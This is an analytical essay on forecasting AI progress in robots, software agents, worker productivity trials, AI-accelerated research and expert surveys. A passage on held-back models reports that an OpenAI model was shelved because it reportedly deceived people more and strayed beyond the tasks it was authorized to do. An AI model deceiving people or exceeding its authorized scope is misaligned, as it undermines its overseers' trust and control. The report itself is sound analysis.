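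Robots may also not need so much data. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that a small version of its robot model can adapt to a completely new robot body with a few hours of data. More surprisingly, general language models are good at controlling robots. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm and some brushes. By its fifth attempt, the model had painted a very good picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. By November, language models held the top two places in the evaluation company Playground's index of robot control, ahead of every model designed for robots.

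These models seem to have learned much of what they need from text and images, which Goldberg's comparison doesn't count as robot data. Robot data is still necessary, though. Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to move a robot's joints themselves, but could complete real tasks when they supervised an already trained controller.

The data gap is therefore a good explanation of why robots lagged behind chatbots, but a poor basis for predicting when they will catch up. Such predictions, like forecasts based on the brain's computing power, depend on the assumption that the task requires whatever one method requires.

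### Results in simulation and on laboratory robots

In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), language models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model practised each of ten tasks five times and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted the task in ten scenes with new rooms, lighting and layouts.

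OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 61 successes in 100 episodes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had 43. Astra's results varied so much by task that 61% is a poor estimate of its success rate on any one of them. It succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart and walking to a goal, which together account for 40 of its 61 successes. No model got any laundry into the washing machine, and all the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes.

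Even a perfect score in ten scenes is consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%. The robot also couldn't damage real objects, and its hands didn't wear out.

Results on real robots are lower. In Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), the best language model fully completes one in ten of the hardest tasks on the RoboDojo-RC benchmark. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs $115 in model use.

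The rate of improvement is much more impressive. Playground has tracked five benchmarks since January 2025. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, then to 43% in the next three months. Playground calculates that if this faster pace lasted another year, the best system would complete about nine in ten of the hardest tasks, at about three minutes and $12 each. At the slower pace of the past two years, it would complete about a quarter.

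Three months is a short period for projecting a year ahead, and two new models produced most of the jump. The projected savings also come entirely from fewer failures. A system that succeeds nine times as often needs a ninth as many attempts per success, but each attempt would still take about three minutes.

### What 96% means on a production line

In November 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) reported a proof of concept in working Mercedes-Benz factories in Hungary and Germany. Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid, running DeepMind's new model, picked and packed car parts with 96% success. It took metal brackets from bulk bins in the order the line needed them and put them in a container for the assembly workers.

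This is better evidence of readiness than a laboratory test, because the parts, bins and surroundings were those of a real factory. But Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials, how long the task took or the pace of the line, as *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网, points out. If the robot succeeded in 24 of 25 trials, its true success rate could be from about 80% to 99.9%, whereas 960 successes in 1,000 trials would narrow the range to about 95% to 97%.

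The meaning of a success rate also depends on what counts as one success. Suppose a container holds ten brackets and errors are independent. If the robot gets 96% of brackets right, about 66% of containers will be entirely right. If it gets 96% of containers entirely right, it gets about 99.6% of brackets right, which is a failure rate of about 0.4% per bracket instead of 4%.

Taking 96% as the rate per pick, a robot that makes 60 picks an hour fails 2.4 times an hour, or about 19 times in an eight-hour shift. The cost of those failures depends mostly on what happens next:

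- If the robot notices that it has dropped a bracket and picks up another within 30 seconds, it loses a little over a minute an hour. A factory could easily accept that.
- If it stops until a worker comes, and each stop lasts five minutes, it works for 25 minutes on average and then waits for five. It spends a sixth of the shift waiting, and one worker could look after at most six such robots, even if no two ever stopped at once.
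- If it packs the wrong bracket without noticing, the error reaches the assembly line. One stoppage there could cost more than the robot saves in a shift.

At a 99.9% success rate, the same robot would fail about once every two shifts, and even the five-minute stops would hardly matter. A robot that still succeeded 96% of the time but corrected nearly all its own errors would be about as useful. A forecaster predicting when factories will buy such robots should therefore consider how often the robots recover without help, as well as their success rate.

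### Robots that have worked whole shifts

Figure, a Californian company that makes humanoid robots, published an unusually detailed account of their factory work in November 2025. Its Figure 02 robots had loaded sheet-metal parts for welding at BMW's plant in South Carolina, in ten-hour shifts on weekdays. The company reported that the robots had run for more than 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 parts, which went into more than 30,000 cars.

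That comes to about 72 parts an hour. Figure's target was to load three parts every 84 seconds, or almost 130 an hour if the robot never had to wait. The production line may have slowed it down. The company also aimed to place more than 99% of parts correctly with no human interventions in a shift, but it did not publish a record of how often the robots met these targets. The forearm broke more often than any other component, a kind of failure that testing the software alone would miss.

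By late 2025, a humanoid robot could do one factory job for hundreds of hours, which is much more than a demonstration. But without knowing how many times people had intervened, nobody outside the company could tell how close the robot was to working alone.

Large totals can also come from low throughput over many months. In the same month, Agility Robotics announced that Digit, its two-legged warehouse robot, had moved more than 100,000 plastic totes at a site in Georgia. Its commercial contract there had begun about 17 months earlier, so the average was roughly 200 a day, which a person might move in an hour or two. Agility also kept Digit in a separate area from the workers, which protects them if it falls but limits the jobs it can do.

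Robots built for narrower tasks have run for much longer. Rethink Robotics, which Brooks co-founded, made a one-armed factory robot called Sawyer. One Sawyer has run for 35,236 hours, equivalent to four years without a break and 28 times the running time that Figure reported.

Narrowing the task removes most of the difficulties of manipulation. Sawyer stands on a fixed base, so it doesn't have to balance. Engineers choose a gripper for the part it will handle and arrange for that part to arrive in the same position each time, so the robot needs little ability to recognise objects or adapt its grip. However, someone has to set it up again for every new job. Operating hours don't measure how often the robot fails to pick up a part, but a factory is unlikely to keep a robot running for that long unless it is useful.

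Goldberg thinks that robots like this could also help close the data gap. He recommends using conventional engineering to make robots good enough for a particular job, then collecting data while customers use them. If he is right, narrow robots would lead to general ones, but gradually, because the data would come only as fast as customers bought the narrow robots.

### Robots in homes

Forecasts of home robots have a poor record. In 1983 a Wall Street analyst told *Time* magazine that the real market for personal robots was ten years away. In 2005 South Korea's information minister predicted that every Korean household would have a robot by 2020. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, chart many such predictions and find that general-purpose robots have always seemed about a decade away. They still think that evidence of real progress is now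 mounting. The missed forecasts are a good reason to be sceptical of the next one, but they were about much less capable machines.

Homes are harder for robots to work in than factories because no engineer arranges the objects, every home is different, and children and pets wander through. A company can sell a robot that can't yet handle these conditions by having a person control it remotely. In October 2025, 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 home humanoid. The company said that NEO would do simple chores itself and that owners could book a 1X employee to guide it through the others. In a *Wall Street Journal* test that month, a remote operator controlled the robot throughout, and loading three items into a dishwasher took about five minutes.

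At that speed, a load of 24 items would take 40 minutes of the operator's time, so the robot would save the owner work without reducing total human work. It would also let a stranger see inside the home. The robot relied on human help throughout this test, whereas Waymo's cars need remote help about once every 200 miles.

Remote operation can lead to autonomy because every chore an operator completes is also a recorded example for training. A high assistance rate at launch is therefore weak evidence about how much help robots will need in the long run. The share of chores that robots finish alone in ordinary homes, and its change from month to month, would be more informative. Lellouche (2026), in *Google dévoile Gemini Robotics 2, une IA pour robot humanoïde*, judged that humanoids still could not do much without a remote operator as of July 2026.

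A home robot also has to choose safe actions, and a model that behaves well in conversation may not do so when it controls a robot. Bhamidipaty and colleagues gave five Claude models the same everyday situations twice, first as written questions and then as tasks for a simulated robot. The models nearly always gave safe and honest written answers, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when they controlled the robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The tests were designed to provoke failures, so the rate in real homes would probably be much lower, but even one in a thousand would be far too high.

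NEO's designers tried to reduce the physical danger by making the robot light, at about 30 kilograms, and moving its joints with tendons instead of stiff gears. This may be the kind of mechanical change that Brooks said walking robots would need. Whether it is enough depends on how often the robot falls and on whom, which can be learned only from long use in homes.

The home robots that people already own in large numbers avoid nearly all these problems. iRobot, another company that Brooks co-founded, introduced the Roomba vacuum cleaner in 2002 and has sold tens of millions of robots. A Roomba has no hands and can't fall on anyone, and if it misses a spot, it can clean it on a later run.

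## AI agents in real work

AI agents that work through software reached ordinary users well before humanoid robots did, but in 2025 most of them worked under close supervision. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November of that year. Their main results cover the 86 survey responses about agents that had real users, in full production or in a pilot. Of the 60 responses to a question about autonomy, 68% described an agent that took at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 47% described one that took fewer than five.

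### How organisations got unreliable agents into use

Reliability was these developers' biggest technical problem, yet their agents were in use. Judging by the interviews, the teams worked around the problem by limiting what the agents did. In 16 of the 20 cases, engineers had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent that helps clinicians get insurance approval for treatments always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews the medical need, then identifies risks. Another investigates faults in live software but can only read the system and write reports for engineers. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and only in an isolated environment with strict automatic checks.

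Many of these agents were slow, but this rarely mattered. Teams reported that agents taking minutes to respond were still about ten times faster than the people who had done the work before. Switching to a better model did not always help, because new models sometimes broke workflows engineers had built around an old one, so one team kept running older models alongside the new ones.

The reason for the tight limits on steps is less clear. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, think the limits reflect what the models could not do. They tested models on 150 tasks at a simulated online shop in December 2025, and even the best model failed about 40% of them. If they are right, organisations should loosen the limits as models improve.

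Pan and colleagues put more weight on how hard it is to check an agent's work. An AI agent's mistake in insurance work may be noticed only when a patient's approval is delayed or someone loses money, so a person has to review the work however good the model is. They expect many organisations to choose to keep human review. On this view, organisations would first give agents long jobs in programming, where automatic tests can quickly catch many mistakes. That is roughly what happened in 2026, but models also improved a great deal that year, so both explanations are probably partly right.

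The survey is now a year old. Pan and colleagues are working on a direct audit of deployed agents, which should be better evidence than developers' own descriptions. For now, the signs of change come mainly from advanced users. In November, software engineer Martin Fowler's website published *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (2026), a guide to building agents for jobs that take days or weeks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work in the company's research organisation. Ten steps is no longer a typical limit for users like these. It may still be typical at a bank or a hospital, especially since Pan and colleagues found many of their respondents through AI events and their own professional networks, where people are probably less cautious than average.

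### Trials of people working with AI

An agent that needs supervision is still useful if it saves more time than people spend supervising it. Researchers can test this by randomly choosing which tasks people can use AI on. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) reviews trials of this kind in programming and medicine.

METR ran the best-known study of AI in real software work in early 2025, with 16 experienced developers doing 246 tasks on open-source projects they already knew well. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it. Afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. According to Lobentanzer, checking, debugging and integrating the AI's code took more time than the AI had saved by writing it.

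In a trial of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, by contrast, freelancers who used it built a small web server 56% faster than those who didn't. That task was self-contained, whereas METR's developers were working on large projects and had detailed knowledge of them that the AI largely lacked.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) published the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* but consider them unreliable. The table compares both trials with one at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). In that trial, 238 doctors worked either as usual or with one of two AI tools, Nabla and DAX, that listen to appointments and draft the notes.

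| Trial | Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, early 2025 | 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| METR, from August 2025 | 10 developers from the first trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| METR, from August 2025 | 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |
| UCLA | Doctors with Nabla | 9.5% shorter | 1.8% to 17.2% shorter |
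| UCLA | Doctors with DAX | 1.7% shorter | 9.4% shorter to 5.9% longer |

METR's second trial probably underestimates the benefit of AI, because the people and tasks that stood to gain most were missing from it. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants told METR they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made working without AI even less attractive.

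The slowdown of early 2025 is therefore a poor guide to AI's effect now, but the size of the current effect is hard to estimate. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis posted on an online forum, estimates a speed-up of about 20% under assumptions deliberately chosen to favour AI. Even that estimate would not account for developers who did not take part in the experiment at all.

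METR has since tried a design in which every participant gets AI, so nobody has a reason to avoid taking part. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to speed up a script for training a model. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, or Claude Fable 5, from June. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The design can't show how either group would compare with people working without AI, and the pilot's single task had a clear numerical goal, which suits AI better than most work does. Still, the pilot is strong evidence against treating a result from one generation of models as a lasting fact about AI.

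The UCLA doctors used the tools in only about a third of their visits, so the table understates Nabla's effect when they used it. If the whole saving came from those visits, Nabla cut the time spent on those notes by roughly 30%. The saving per note may be smaller if doctors use it in every visit, because these doctors could choose the visits where they expected it to help. A hospital deciding whether to buy the tool should still use the 9.5% figure unless it can get doctors to use it more.

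Users' impressions were as unreliable in medicine as in programming. In a study of 252 doctors, 86.5% thought an AI note-taker had reduced their documentation time, but their impressions had no overall relationship to the measured change. Companies that sell such tools also have an incentive to report the most favourable figure. Microsoft advertised an average saving of five minutes per appointment for its note-taker, DAX, while a comparison of 99 clinicians found a saving of about 46 seconds per patient and more time spent on records after hours. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, since Microsoft's may include work other than writing notes.

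The benefits of AI assistance vary between workers. A study of 5,172 customer-support staff found that an AI assistant raised productivity by 15% on average. Most of the gain went to less experienced workers, and the most experienced sometimes did slightly worse work with the assistant. The average gain in one group is therefore a weak predictor of the gain in another.

Individual productivity gains may not increase what a firm produces. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses 300 million work events at 718 firms to compare firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Agents made programmers more productive at writing code, but the firms' software output rose by less. Colleagues took longer to review the code, commented on it more and sent a larger share of it back for revision. Such a company could gain more from faster code review than from a better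 model.

### OpenAI's record of its own agents

OpenAI has published some of the most detailed figures on agents doing real work, based on tasks its own researchers give them. Its November 2026 report, summarised in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, estimates how often agents finished without human help.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
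|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October the agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could handle at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate. The agents improved by more than the table suggests if researchers gave them harder work as they came to trust them, and by less if researchers learned to pick tasks that suit agents.

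A success rate of 46% on tasks of two to four hours is also far lower than one would expect from METR's tests, on which recent models have a time horizon of about a working week. Naam likewise found a large gap between laboratory tests and research tasks inside companies.

From August to mid-October, the success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. Monitoring mostly requires noticing when something looks wrong, while code for serving models has to be fast as well as correct and fit into a large existing system. A manager deciding which of these jobs to hand over would therefore learn little from an overall average.

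When checking an agent's work takes little time, a moderate improvement in the success rate can make delegating much more valuable. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, while explaining it to an agent and checking the result would take 30 minutes. At a 23% success rate, delegating saves about 11 minutes per task on average. At 46%, it saves about 53 minutes, nearly five times as much. A firm that found agents barely worth using in March could have found them clearly useful by October.

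That calculation counts a task as a failure if the agent needs help, but helping the agent finish is often worthwhile. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, researchers stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Counting only unaided work would have excluded most of these successes, though treating them all as automation would have ignored the researchers' help.

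The difference matters for OpenAI's claim, in the same report, that it had built an "automated research intern". The company defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is mostly a claim of demonstrated capability. It is compatible with a 35% unaided success rate on tasks of less than a day, because the definition allows human direction and sets no minimum success rate. A forecaster who had predicted an "AI research intern" as dependable as a human one could reasonably say that OpenAI had not built one.

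### How agents rewrote large programs in days

Some successes in programming are much larger than you would expect from these percentages. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript software. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), its creator, Jarred Sumner, describes how one engineer supervising Claude converted about 535,000 lines of Bun's code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days.

That is nearly 49,000 lines a day, far more than one person could read carefully. The engineer didn't have to read it all because Bun already had an extensive set of automatic tests. Its developers had written most of them in JavaScript and its close relative TypeScript, so they could run on both the old and new versions. When an agent made a mistake that a test covered, the test failed and the agent could try again. The Rust compiler, which turns the code into a working program, also rejects many common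 memory errors before the program runs.

A rewrite also has an advantage in that the old program already does what the new one should do. If engineers are unsure how the new version should handle an unusual input, they can run the old one and see what it does. Someone building a new product has no such reference, and neither does an insurance agent deciding whether a treatment is necessary. Pan and colleagues found that coding was a rare case where their interviewees had fast automatic checks.

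*The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) describes GitHub's rewrite of the software behind its Copilot agent, which produced more than 800,000 lines of Rust. One engineer, supported by a team, did most of the work in about three and a half months and put the AI bill at about $120,000. The engineer estimated that the rewrite would once have taken a whole team a year or two. Developers in METR's study showed how wrong such estimates can be, but even if a team could have done it in half that time, the saving in labour would be large.

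These rewrites show that agents can be ready for very long jobs when tests are thorough, even if they fail at much shorter ones elsewhere. The rewrites are weaker evidence about programming in general, because tests catch only the errors someone thought to test for, and the maintainers in METR's study rejected half of the code changes that had passed. To predict where agents will take on large jobs next, forecasters could look for other work with good automatic checks, or for fields where people are building them.

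### Capable models that companies held back

A model can also go unused for reasons largely unrelated to whether it can do the work. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because of a leap in the model's hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software. Epoch AI (2026), in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, judged that the model was about seven months ahead of the previous trend in exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was less clear.

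People had less access to the model because it was more capable. Someone who judged AI capability by the products on sale in May would have underestimated it. The gap did not last long. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but held it back. In September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It reportedly deceived people more and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. Such a model is not ready for deployment, but it may be at least as good at the tasks themselves as the models on sale. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra,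 in November.

Both delays lasted only weeks or months, so they can't explain why a technology would remain unused for years. They matter more for short-term forecasts. Future delays may be longer, since OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

Safety concerns can restrict a model even inside the company that built it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI confined Astra to more secure research systems after preliminary evidence that it might have critical hacking capabilities. In the following week, the affected research projects used 59% less computing power on Astra-class models, but researchers offset about 85% of that drop by shifting computing power to other models.

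### Why internal use is a separate threshold

Forecasts about AI automating AI research depend on what happens inside a few laboratories, not on when the public gets the models, because AI companies can use their own models. Their researchers are experts who can often tell when the model is wrong. Many of their experiments produce a score, and a failed experiment usually wastes only computing time. The company also pays what it costs to run the model, not the price it charges customers. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October, and few other employers would pay that much.

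According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic will have met its threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" when its models are improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. Neither condition depends on customers or the wider economy. In November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

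METR staff spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic trying to measure how much AI speeds up AI development. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports their estimate that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace, with about 80% of the acceleration tentatively attributed to AI assistance. Cotra, who works at METR but was not part of this project, concludes that Anthropic has probably crossed its threshold already. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had crossed an early-warning threshold by 15 July.

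The estimate is very uncertain. Depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, it ranges from 1.1 times the earlier pace, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9 times. It falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Most of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which agents tend to do best. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

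Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. The main reason to doubt the extrapolation is that the parts of research AI can't do may limit its overall speed. If agents did 80% of the work on a project instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the project would go only five times faster. In its September report, OpenAI expects bottlenecks of this kind and notes that people still set priorities and decide which results to pursue. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what its agents wrote.

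METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace at Anthropic from rising further over the next year. Agents may also take over more of the remaining work, which would raise the limit on how much they can speed up a project. If they did 95% of a project's work instantly, it could go up to 20 times faster. The extrapolation therefore depends less on how quickly agents do their current work than on how soon they can take over the planning and judgement that researchers still do themselves. This could happen while most hospitals and banks still had a person check an agent's work every few steps.

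## What forecasters were asked and how their forecasts turned out

The best-known dates for human-level AI come from surveys of experts, and the answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI venues. The results included two dates, 69 years apart, for what looks like the same event.

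### One survey, two dates

One question, which 1,714 researchers answered, was about "high-level machine intelligence". Grace and colleagues define this as the point when machines without human help can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other, with 774 answers, was about "full automation of labor", when people could build machines to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents to both questions were to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. Both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption".

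The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of the first milestone by 2047 and of the second by 2116. But occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation, and the second date should be no later than the first. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also had gaps of more than sixty years between the two dates.

Grace and colleagues do not know why answers to the two questions differed, but they offer several possible explanations. Only the task question asked respondents to assume that no major disruption would hold back science. Before the occupation question, respondents had to estimate when four particular jobs would be automated and name one that would be among the last automated, which may have made them think harder about obstacles. Some may have associated occupations, but not tasks, with physical work. Others may have taken the occupation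 question to be about adoption, despite the instruction.

If the adoption explanation is right, these researchers gave a date for wide use when asked about feasibility. Historical lags of several decades between invention and wide use make this plausible, but the survey results can't distinguish it from the other explanations. The journal version of the paper, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), omits the adoption explanation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the 2116 estimate as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment", which contradicts the instruction respondents received.

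Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found evidence that people report the task date far more widely than the occupation date. He combined the answers to both questions and got a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Combining the answers avoids choosing whichever date suits an argument, but 2073 is a compromise between two answers that can't both be right. Adamczewski is only moderately confident that this approach is an improvement.

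The averages also don't show how much the researchers disagreed. Many thought full automation of occupations by 2100 was almost certain, and many others thought it had almost no chance, so not many held a view near the average.

Even within the task question, the answers depended heavily on how it was asked. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until the chance would reach certain levels, and their median answer for 50% was 20 years. The other half gave the chance within certain numbers of years. Their median was 30% within 20 years and 50% within 40 years, twice as long as the first group's answer.

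Comparing rounds of the survey is safer because the wording stays nearly the same. Between 2016 and 2022, the task date moved only from 2061 to 2060. It then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year, during which ChatGPT launched.

All these dates are for an extreme milestone. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that "every task" is a much higher bar than most tasks and includes physical work. A researcher could therefore expect AI to do most office work by 2030 and still answer 2047.

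### A panel that forecasts AI products

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) uses a milestone closer to deployment. It regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's April and May 2026 forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist. The table compares LEAP's definition of AGI with the definitions in the 2023 survey.

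| Milestone | Work included | Cost | Must be on sale? | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task (2023 survey) | All tasks, including physical ones | Cheaper than people | No | 2047 |
| Every occupation (2023 survey) | All occupations, including physical ones | Cheaper than people | No | 2116 |
| AGI (LEAP, 2026) | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, done better than a 90th-percentile professional | Up to five times the cost of people | Yes | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

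LEAP's experts seem considerably more cautious than the researchers who gave 2047, even though their own date, 2050, is only three years later. LEAP's definition leaves out physical work and allows AI to cost more than a person, both of which should make its date earlier. It also requires a commercial product, which should make the date later, but perhaps not by much, since AI companies held back their most capable models in 2026 for only weeks or months. LEAP's experts also answered two and a half years after those researchers, when AI was far more capable, which is another reason to expect an earlier date.

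The 2050 date is also conditional. The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, assuming it would happen, a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives overall chances of about 20%, 40% and 60%. The overall chance would reach 50% in about 2057, though this estimate is rough because it combines medians that may come from different people.

The experts thought AI could change the world without reaching AGI. They gave an average 70% chance that by 2040 AI's impact would be at least comparable to that of electricity. This is a forecast about use, and the probability is much higher than the roughly 20% they gave for AGI by 2039.

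*Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* also reports that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress. A reader commented that this summary had probably misreported the answers. The question had asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario as the best match for reality at the end of 2030, which is not the probability of that scenario. An expert who was sure that progress would be moderate, but expected 23% of colleagues to call it rapid, would give the same answer as one who saw a 23% chance that everyone would call it rapid.

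LEAP's AGI question avoids this problem by asking for the chance that more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. The rapid scenario poses another difficulty because it combines several achievements, including prize-worthy novels, software engineering beyond any human and new cures for cancer. AI could well achieve only some of these, and panel members would then have to decide which scenario was closest.

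Good Judgment, the company behind the Superforecasters, separately criticized LEAP's February 2026 results on when AI would match Superforecasters at forecasting. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) argues that the full report "tells a very different story from the summary". Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the value of human forecasters, but its advice to read the report is sound. By July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* had concluded that several AI systems had probably matched superforecasters on that benchmark.

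### How short-term capability forecasts turned out

Forecasts for 2050 can't be scored yet, but LEAP's forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon are easier to judge. This horizon is the length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, and the longest was 1.5 hours when the April survey began. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. By 8 May, while the survey was still open, Claude Mythos Preview had reached 3.1 hours.

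METR's November update put the 50% horizon of recent models at about a working week. The 80% horizon has typically been a tenth to a quarter of the 50% horizon, which would make it about 4 to 10 hours. The forecasts for the end of 2026 were therefore almost certainly too low.

The experts' longer forecast now looks even more cautious. They expected the horizon to more than double in the eight months to the end of 2026, but then to grow only about 2.4-fold over the following three or four years, reaching eight hours in 2030. They may have expected progress to slow sharply, or they may have thought less carefully about the later date.

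Some forecasters did much better. The AI Digest surveyed 421 people at the end of 2024 and start of 2025 about where AI would stand at the end of 2025. The table gives the results from Epoch AI's review.

| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
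| Cybench: professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: extremely hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

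The median forecasts were close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too high on SWE-bench Verified and too low on the other two. So not everyone underestimated AI's capabilities in 2025. But these forecasters were unusual in that most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

Those who expected this by 2030 forecast the 2025 results about as well as those who expected it later, so accuracy in forecasting benchmarks gives little reason to prefer one group's long-term forecasts. Two people can expect the same scores and still disagree about what the scores mean for real work. Epoch AI cites as an example Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that human-level AI is decades away.

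The same people forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. They gave a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high, and it did. Some of their reasoning was wrong, though the 30% forecast itself was not necessarily wrong. Many forecasters had not expected models to give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons, but a 2025 model seems able to do so.

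### Why so many forecasts were too slow

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026), a writer and LEAP panellist, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most. AI experts did somewhat better, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

Todd also scored his own forecasts. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It reached about 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he forecast 23% for the end of 2026, but AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025. He had been more optimistic than most of the panel on both benchmarks.

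He gives two main reasons for these misses. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% as a small step that might be followed by one from 10% to 12%. On the kind of curve that benchmark scores tend to follow, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%.

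The first reason also means the misses are not independent. Anyone who assumed in early 2025 that the faster trend would fade would have made forecasts that were too low for mathematics, programming and time horizons alike. Misses that share a cause are much weaker evidence of a general bias than the same number of misses with different causes.

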